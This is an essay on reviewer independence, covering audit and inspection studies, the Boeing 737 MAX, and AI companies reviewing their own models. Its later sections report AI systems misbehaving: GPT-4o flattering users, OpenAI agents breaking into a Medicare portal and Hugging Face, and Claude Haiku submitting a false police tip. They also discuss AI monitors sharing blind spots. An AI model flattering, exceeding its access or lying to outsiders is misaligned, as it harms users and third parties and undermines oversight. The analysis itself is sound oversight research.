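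Many auditors who charged the usual price cannot have taken all the required measurements, because an honest audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants emitted more dust than the law allowed, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

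Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

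Plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings varied. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the reduction depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

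The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment achieved by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but no comparison group received all the reforms except the bonus. The researchers expected the reforms to depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants still chose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep getting work.

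Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. Neither safeguard prevented the false readings. An auditor who has to leave one plant after three years can use a record of leniency to win work at another, so limiting how long auditors stay does little if companies still choose the replacement.

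These were small and medium-sized plants, and their regulator considered the audits useless and hardly read them, so audits elsewhere may be much more honest. Still, industrial companies can often choose and pay the assessor of a safety system, and nobody routinely repeats a random fifth of the assessor's work.

### Do returning inspectors find less?

Familiarity seems to have a smaller effect. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for large brands checking whether their suppliers broke rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. It reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

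The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix some problems after each one. The table shows their estimates.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
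| The team included men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

The drop of 0.3 is about 4%, half the drop when the supplier paid. Two extra training courses would roughly make up for it. But a small percentage drop in the problems a reviewer finds can mean a larger percentage rise in those missed. If an auditor normally found 80 of 100 violations, a 4% drop would reduce that to about 77 and raise the number missed from 20 to about 23, or by 16%.

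The result for mixed teams may be partly due to workers telling them more. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women, and that these women spoke more openly to female auditors. If so, an auditor with full access to a factory can still fail to learn what its workers know.

The auditing company mostly assigned people by language and availability, so it had no obvious reason to send familiar auditors to better factories. However, nobody independently repeated these audits, unlike in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges did so. A returning auditor may have overlooked a violation, or noticed it and let it pass. The factory may also have improved in ways the researchers could not measure.

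In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) avoided part of this problem by counting product recalls after FDA inspections of medical-device plants. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, for its article *UI study*, that fewer violations might mean a better plant, whereas recalls are harder to manipulate.

The data covered seven years, 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. A good inspection result reliably predicted fewer recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but did so less reliably on return visits.

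The 57% figure is less certain than the 21% figure because the study's online appendix lists only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. Plants that made high-risk devices were also more likely to get the same investigator again. The researchers adjusted for the type of device and the plant's recent recalls, but they couldn't assign investigators at random. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, since a careful manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling.

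The appendix also casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that investigators go easy on people they know. Returning investigators were not measurably less likely to give a plant the harshest result, though the estimate is imprecise and could easily have missed a fall as small as the one in the factory audits. In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen suggested instead that the plant relaxes its standards when it knows who is coming. If so, the review could become less useful even if the reviewer stayed just as strict.

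The researchers estimated that sending a different investigator each time could prevent about 100 recalls a year, for an extra $800,000 in travel costs. That would be cheap, at $8,000 per recall prevented, but the estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same investigator caused the additional recalls.

### Can knowing a client make the review better?

The same studies show the value of experience. In the factory audits, teams with more experienced members reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the last. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company reported roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. That difference is several times the drop in reported violations associated with a returning auditor. Someone who has seen hundreds of factories knows where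 managers hide things and how to tell, for instance, that a factory uses child labour when the children are absent that day.

Knowing the particular site can also help. Of the 1,570 repeat inspections of medical-device plants, 423 came after a different investigator had visited in between. Each consecutive return by the same investigator was associated with about a 22% higher risk of a recall, while returns after a gap were associated with about a 40% lower risk. The 40% figure rests on few cases, but it would make sense if investigators remembered a plant's weaknesses and the break kept its managers from getting comfortable with the investigator.

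Research on financial auditors gives the clearest warning against changing reviewers too often. In 2004 the accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies that had published fraudulent accounts with similar companies that had not. Fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and they found no evidence that it became more likely in long relationships. A large company's accounts take time to learn, so a new auditor has to rely more on what managers say. But troubled companies may also change auditors more often, in which case new auditors would simply have worse clients.

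Compulsory rotation reduces that problem, because a rule decides when the auditor leaves. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. In 2015 Mara Cameran and colleagues reported that Italian companies' earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change than later in the new auditor's term. Earnings quality is an indirect measure, inferred from patterns in the accounts, but the result suggests that new auditors do miss things at first.

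Governments have drawn different conclusions. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can stay. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator supported requiring companies to change audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

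The American rule is closer to what the inspection studies support. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors, and the returning auditors they studied all worked for the same company. A new person from the same firm can read the old files without having spent years getting to know the client's managers. But changing the person would not help if the whole firm depends on the client's fees, because the new partner would have the same reason to be lenient as the old one.

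### How did the 737 MAX's flight-control software pass review?

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how little access can achieve when the developer employs the reviewer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft in the United States, lets some manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, are meant to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and they work among the engineers whose designs they check. Aviation's software standard also lets a colleague check a programmer's work, but Boeing's representatives were acting for the regulator.

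The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on the reading of only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement.

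False sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Democratic staff of the same committee then investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several chances to catch the fault.

In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system that adjusted the aircraft's trim, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and additional pilot training. An email about the meeting shows that an authorized representative agreed. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA gave it less attention.

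In 2016, an authorized representative asked about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. An outsider might never have known enough to ask those questions. But his colleagues at the company dismissed his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell its customers or the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

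The committee documented cases in which the FAA's own experts found a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers sided with the company. Boeing did not pay those managers, so money cannot explain this as it does in Gujarat. Many staff thought that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

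Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took that as evidence that the rules were inadequate. It also blamed pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, poor assumptions about pilots and a lack of openness at Boeing, so better-protected reviewers alone might not have prevented the crashes.

### How much pressure did Boeing's reviewers feel?

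In November 2016, at the busiest stage of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure. About one in three respondents had felt "potential undue pressure" from managers over safety approvals, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The survey covered several types of airliner, so it can't show how much pressure there was on the MAX in particular.

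A *Wall Street Journal* article that a user reposted on a pilots' forum, under a title beginning *From WSJ*, adds that more than 80% of respondents were confident Boeing had procedures to deal with such pressure. If both figures cover the same people, at least an eighth of them felt possible pressure and still trusted the procedures. Boeing could therefore point to a well-understood complaints process while many of its reviewers were under pressure.

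Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA opened inquiries into possible undue pressure at Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can take over a critical flight control without a command from the crew, which would have included MCAS. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. It also approves each new manufacturer's employee who will check designs on its behalf, and can fine a supervisor who interferes with that employee's work.

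The law gave these reviewers more managerial independence, but the manufacturer still employs them. In interviews from May to July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Probing Whether Boeing Employees Being Pressured* (2021). The FAA wrote to Boeing that its culture appeared to discourage these reviewers from speaking openly with the agency. These findings are not a fair test of the new law, because individual approval did not begin until 2022. They also don't show that the problem had grown since 2016, because the two surveys asked different questions.

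### When does contact with operators affect the reviewer?

These studies examine how close reviewers are to the people they review. None measured how often developers spoke to operators, and a Boeing engineer could talk to airline pilots every day without making the FAA any less independent.

The findings do apply when close contact includes the reviewer, which is one of the three ways it can weaken review. A tester who travels with the embedded engineers, eats with them and works to their deadlines is in much the same position as the returning auditor, and if the developer also pays the tester, the Gujarat results are relevant too. Operators can add to the pressure. Airlines save money when pilots need less training, so a reviewer who asked for more training would have displeased the airlines as well as Boeing.

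More contact between Boeing and pilots might have helped, because most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, the system pushed the same aircraft's nose down on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the control MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew never learned about them.

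Even with a direct line to Boeing, there would have been less than a day to understand the report and warn other crews. After the crash, no pilot's description was needed to draw attention to the fault. Yet the MAX was still in service when the second crash happened 132 days later. The FAA grounded it three days after that, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

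## What happens when an AI company builds, runs and reviews its own models?

An AI company that builds, runs and reviews its own models can undo a fault within days once users complain about it, but can take months to discover that a model has interfered with people who never chose to use it. The company's own checks may share the mistaken assumptions behind a fault, and the main laws on advanced AI largely let it choose its outside reviewers.

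### Why is contact closer than in other industries?

A company that hosts its own AI model can replace it for every user at once. People who use ChatGPT or Claude send messages to computers that the company controls and never hold a copy of the model. The company loses this control over any model it lets people download. Boeing could not change the software on every 737 MAX overnight, because the airlines had the aircraft. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly but then had to wait while customers repaired their machines.

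The company can also keep transcripts, which record a model's messages and actions step by step. An engineer at an AI company can often open the transcript to see a failure, while the engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's study had to drive to the factory to see a machine fail.

AI companies are also heavy users of their own models. Their staff use the models to write code, and much of a model's training and testing consists of having it attempt tasks, sometimes on real websites. In these cases the company is both developer and operator, so no report has to pass between separate organizations.

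Embedded engineers, such as those at the deployment company OpenAI launched in 2026, extend this contact into customers' offices. An engineer there might discover that employees paste a model's answers into a form that nobody rereads, which a transcript would not show. But these engineers can sit with only a few customers. Someone at home asking ChatGPT about an illness can give feedback only by using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or posting complaints online.

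### How did user ratings help make GPT-4o a flatterer?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, ChatGPT celebrated hunger, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

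The fault came partly from user feedback. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and software scores them using several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

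Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A simplified example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose an answer's total reward R is:

R = (1 − w)Q + wA

Here Q is the answer's score on the main signal, A is its score for user approval, and w is the weight given to approval. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for Q and 0.5 for A, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises w to 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips once w passes one-third, so testing either change alone would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's real system has more signals.

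OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, in four main ways.

| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results were generally good, but no test required for release measured flattery |
| Safety tests | They mostly covered harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
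| Hands-on sessions with OpenAI's own experts | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off |

The user trial was the weakest of these checks for catching flattery because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning users' approval and then checked whether users approved. A flattering model would do well at both stages. Their misses were correlated, as two checkers' misses can be, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

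The expert testers, experienced model designers on OpenAI's staff, judged the model by talking to it at length. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. They had no power to block a release over vague doubts, and OpenAI had to choose between those doubts and good test results. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

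An outside reviewer might have found the gap without talking to the model, by comparing OpenAI's list of required tests with its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, but none of the required tests measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

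### How did users also help to end it?

The closeness that contributed to the fault also let OpenAI correct it quickly. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The exposure time was therefore about five days in total, and about three until the first repair.

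Users both rewarded the flattery and objected to it. A rating usually covers a single answer, and people may enjoy each compliment before noticing, after a weekend, that the model praises everything. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users can also explain what is wrong in a written complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

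A few days of excessive praise probably did most people little harm. Restoring the old model could not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment with the new model's encouragement. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people had acted on such advice.

The repair was also quick because the model had changed abruptly, so users could compare Friday's version with Wednesday's. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, fewer people would have noticed, and ratings might have improved every time. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April, so its users' complaints had not been enough to make it add a test.

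OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics look good. It also planned tests for flattery and an early trial in which volunteers could give direct feedback. These changes give internal testers more power and users a better way to explain their views, but the company that wants to release the model still decides whether to do so.

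### How long did affected outsiders wait to hear?

ChatGPT's users could at least see what was wrong with it, but in two cases from 2026, the people affected did not know an AI model had been involved until its developer told them.

In June, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

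OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so contact could hardly have been closer. But it recorded the breach only after searching back through billions of test and training runs. It then took almost another month to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first read the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

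The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

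In the other case, in July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

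The dates come from *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone. The table compares these dates with those in the Medicare case.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company knew | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The company told the agency affected | 10 September, after at least 29 more days | 7 October, after 9 more days |
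| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable". In both cases the company didn't know what its model had done for most of the delay. Anthropic notified the police faster once it knew. OpenAI's extra weeks mattered because the portal had a security weakness that its owner didn't know about, and a more harmful intruder could have found it too.

Neither incident seems to have done much damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the effects of the police tip and similar incidents as minimal. But the police never explained why the site had treated the tip as spam, so this may have been partly luck. If the tip had gone through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

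Close contact works when somebody sees a fault and complains. Services Australia had seen nothing to complain about, and nobody in Philadelphia had reason to connect one spam message with Anthropic. Some outsiders are better placed to notice, such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI agents broke into in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Police websites and statistics portals rarely have security staff as capable as Hugging Face's.

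A review just before release would not have prevented either incident. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened while the company was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards on its public products. Anthropic's model was already public, but it was doing an internal job. Tests of an agent connected to the internet can affect outsiders, although testing has traditionally been the stage at which developers find faults before anyone gets hurt.

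Someone reviewing the instructions for the Philadelphia task beforehand could have done more good. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A reviewer who had not written that list might have asked what would happen if the random page belonged to a hospital or the police.

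### Who chooses the outside evaluator?

Outside reviewers can find things a company has missed in its own operations. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that reviewers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring had found gaps in it. OpenAI had agreed to that review. Most rules leave companies considerable freedom to decide whether to have an outside review and who conducts it.

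The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but allows the developer's own staff to do this. Companies that sign a code of practice published in 2025, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models as well. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

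California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved. It can comply even if outside evaluators did very little, as long as it reports this accurately. New York's RAISE Act, due to come into force in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

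| Rule | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | The company |
| European Commission's powers under the AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission, which can do the work itself or appoint experts |
| California's Act | No, but the company must disclose how it uses outsiders | The company, if it uses any |

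None of these rules creates a central fund like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment, so evaluators of AI models usually depend on fees from the company they evaluate, donations or a government budget. Even those who take no money from the company need its permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and they may worry that it will refuse them access after a harsh report.

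The Commission's powers come closest to solving this problem, because the company can't pick a lenient evaluator. But using these powers takes staff and expertise, and the powers are mainly meant for cases where a company's own information is not enough or there are signs of a serious risk. Most models will probably be released after review only by evaluators their developers chose.

These rules also fit the cases of 2026 poorly. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, while the Medicare breach involved one that OpenAI had not released. California's law covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of that use. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must also report "critical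 safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a false tip that hurt nobody or a breach that exposed only statistics would probably not qualify.

Some companies go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic publishes risk reports but redacts some passages to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. It gives the full text to an internal team whose job is to challenge the report, and has said it will give it to some external reviewers too. It also asks these readers whether the redactions were justified. This makes it harder to hide an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, provided the readers are free to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, although Anthropic still chooses the readers.

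### What happens when AI reviews the work of AI?

A large AI company's models produce far more text than its staff can read. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew.

In July, an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

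AI greatly increases the number of transcripts the company can review. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 400 years of full-time work to read 9.2 million of them. Without AI, the company could have checked only a small sample, which would almost certainly not have included any of the four incidents among 481 million transcripts.

Claude found all four known incidents and no others, but four incidents are a small test of whether it would catch everything. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). All four also took place in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a setup error had connected it to the internet. Incidents of another kind might be harder to recognise.

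Using the same model as writer and reviewer makes that problem worse, since models share many of their errors even across companies. If Claude did something harmful because it believed the target was simulated, a second copy of Claude might read the transcript, find the belief reasonable and fail to flag the action. The same could happen with code, much of which AI now writes. A company could have one copy of a model write a change and another approve it. That would satisfy the wording of a rule on separation of duties, because the author and approver are different "people", but it would provide little technical independence.

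The first stage did not depend on Claude's judgement, though, because it searched for fixed signs such as web addresses. It could still miss an incident that left no such sign. Anthropic noticed the gap in the July search because it had to prepare a complete set of transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, which had not yet read them.

A search also finds mainly what it is designed to find. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The discovery does not contradict the results, because Anthropic considered the tip much less severe than the break-ins. But an AI reviewer told to look for hacking may not report a lie on a police form, even if it would recognise the lie at once when asked.

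AI review cannot make up for missing safeguards either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault in the channel Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should block its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors, whom outside vendors had vetted, often poorly. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Logs might have revealed the fault, so their absence helps explain how it could last eleven months.

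Anthropic later had a Claude model review everything the contractors had written, and employees read the small share that needed human attention. No team of people could have reviewed 133 million exchanges. Because the review came after the conversations had ended, it could identify misuse but not prevent it.

### Why might an operator want less contact?

Developers and users usually see the power to change a model overnight as a way to fix it, but an operator that depends on the model may see that power as a threat. The Pentagon made that argument about Anthropic, and a federal appeals court accepted it in September 2026.

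The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

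In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had found that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. That case concerned a parallel designation under another law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

The security argument has some merit, whatever the government's motives were. In April 2025, OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but millions of people found that the model behaved differently from the day before. A military unit that had tested a model and planned around its behaviour would have good reason to object to an unannounced change like this. It might object even more strongly if its supplier could make the model refuse an order during an operation.

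But this reasoning applies to any company that hosts its model or supplies updates, including Anthropic's competitors. A supplier without political disagreements may be less likely to use its influence on purpose, but it can still send out a bad update by mistake. If the Pentagon is concerned that a supplier has this influence at all, replacing one AI company with another does not solve the problem.

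An operator could instead keep a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and decide when to accept changes. This would protect it from unwanted updates, but it would wait longer for repairs. It would also need its own experts to judge each new version, and the Pentagon's independent test office now has fewer of them.

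## Can fast feedback and an independent check work together?

Fast feedback and an independent check can work together if the reviewer approves limits on updates in advance and examines the results afterwards, instead of approving each one. This works for changes whose effects people can measure and undo. A change whose first failure could kill someone still needs approval before release.

Close contact can weaken review when managers drop the reviewer, when the reviewer in effect joins the team, or when updates come faster than anyone can review them. None of the main designs prevents all three, so an organisation would have to combine several.

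| Design | What it helps prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved change plan | Updates outpacing review | A full review of the plan before the first update | Dozens of US medical devices have one, but few results are public |
| Approval graded by risk | Managers dropping the reviewer as a source of delay | Someone has to grade every change | Mixed |
| Staged release with automatic reversal | Unreviewed errors reaching everyone at once | Slower release and two versions to run | Clear logic, few controlled comparisons |
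| Separate tester inside the development cycle | Updates outpacing review | A second team, which may grow close to the first | Project Maven used one, but its results are not public |
| Technical authority with its own budget | Managers dropping the reviewer, and the reviewer joining the team | Senior engineers who build nothing | NASA reorganised its version after about a year |
| Incident reports to an outside body | The reviewer hearing only the team's account | Sorting the reports | Long use in medicine, but the benefit is hard to measure |

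### How does a pre-approved change plan work?

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA to make significant changes to an AI medical device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it get permission for some future changes when it applies to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer list these changes and state how well the changed device must perform. The manufacturer should also explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and release it, and should weigh the benefits and risks.

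Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that a plan should cover only a limited number of specific changes. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), these can include accepting data from new equipment, retraining the model or slightly changing its intended use.

Minor changes never needed the FDA's permission, so the manufacturer can make them without a plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't list probably needs a new application. The August 2025 version of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can keep the old version without breaking the plan. If it releases the failed model, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

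The developers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have updated it under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. They kept patients in the test data out of the training data.

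### How many devices have a plan?

Even in the highest of three counts, only one in six newly authorised AI devices had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 among 295 devices in 2025.

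Those two counts add up to 58 plans in two years, more than the first study found in three, so the researchers must have counted differently. Counting the same plan more than once may explain part of the gap. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 12 plans among 86 authorisations, but the FDA had already cleared one of the 12 with an earlier version of the device.

A plan may not be worth the effort for a manufacturer that rarely updates its device. In the same quarter, the FDA took a median of 170.5 days to decide on standard applications, but 29 days for a shorter type that covers some changes to a manufacturer's own device. A company that makes one change a year may prefer the shorter application. A company that updates its device weekly would have about four more updates waiting by the time the FDA decided on the first.

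### Who tests each update?

The FDA reviews the plan, but the manufacturer usually tests each update itself. Its tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the update. A separate tester working inside the development cycle, as MORSE did in Project Maven, could run tests that the developers had never seen. The tester would need protection from the developers' deadlines, and an outside fund could pay the tester, as one paid auditors in Gujarat.

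Frequent updates also give errors more chances to escape. Suppose a test catches 95% of harmful updates, and 10 of the year's 52 updates are harmful. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Developers may want a language model to judge the updates because it is fast and cheap. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no threshold for how well such a judge must perform, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update the judge selects. Nobody has yet shown that this would be practical, but models tend to make the same errors as each other, which is a good reason to try it.

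### Which changes need outside approval?

If only the most dangerous changes need outside approval, managers have less reason to abolish it. A change's risk grade should depend on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Being able to undo the change itself is not enough. For example, a hospital can restore an old alarm setting in a minute, but a patient may already have died because no alarm sounded.

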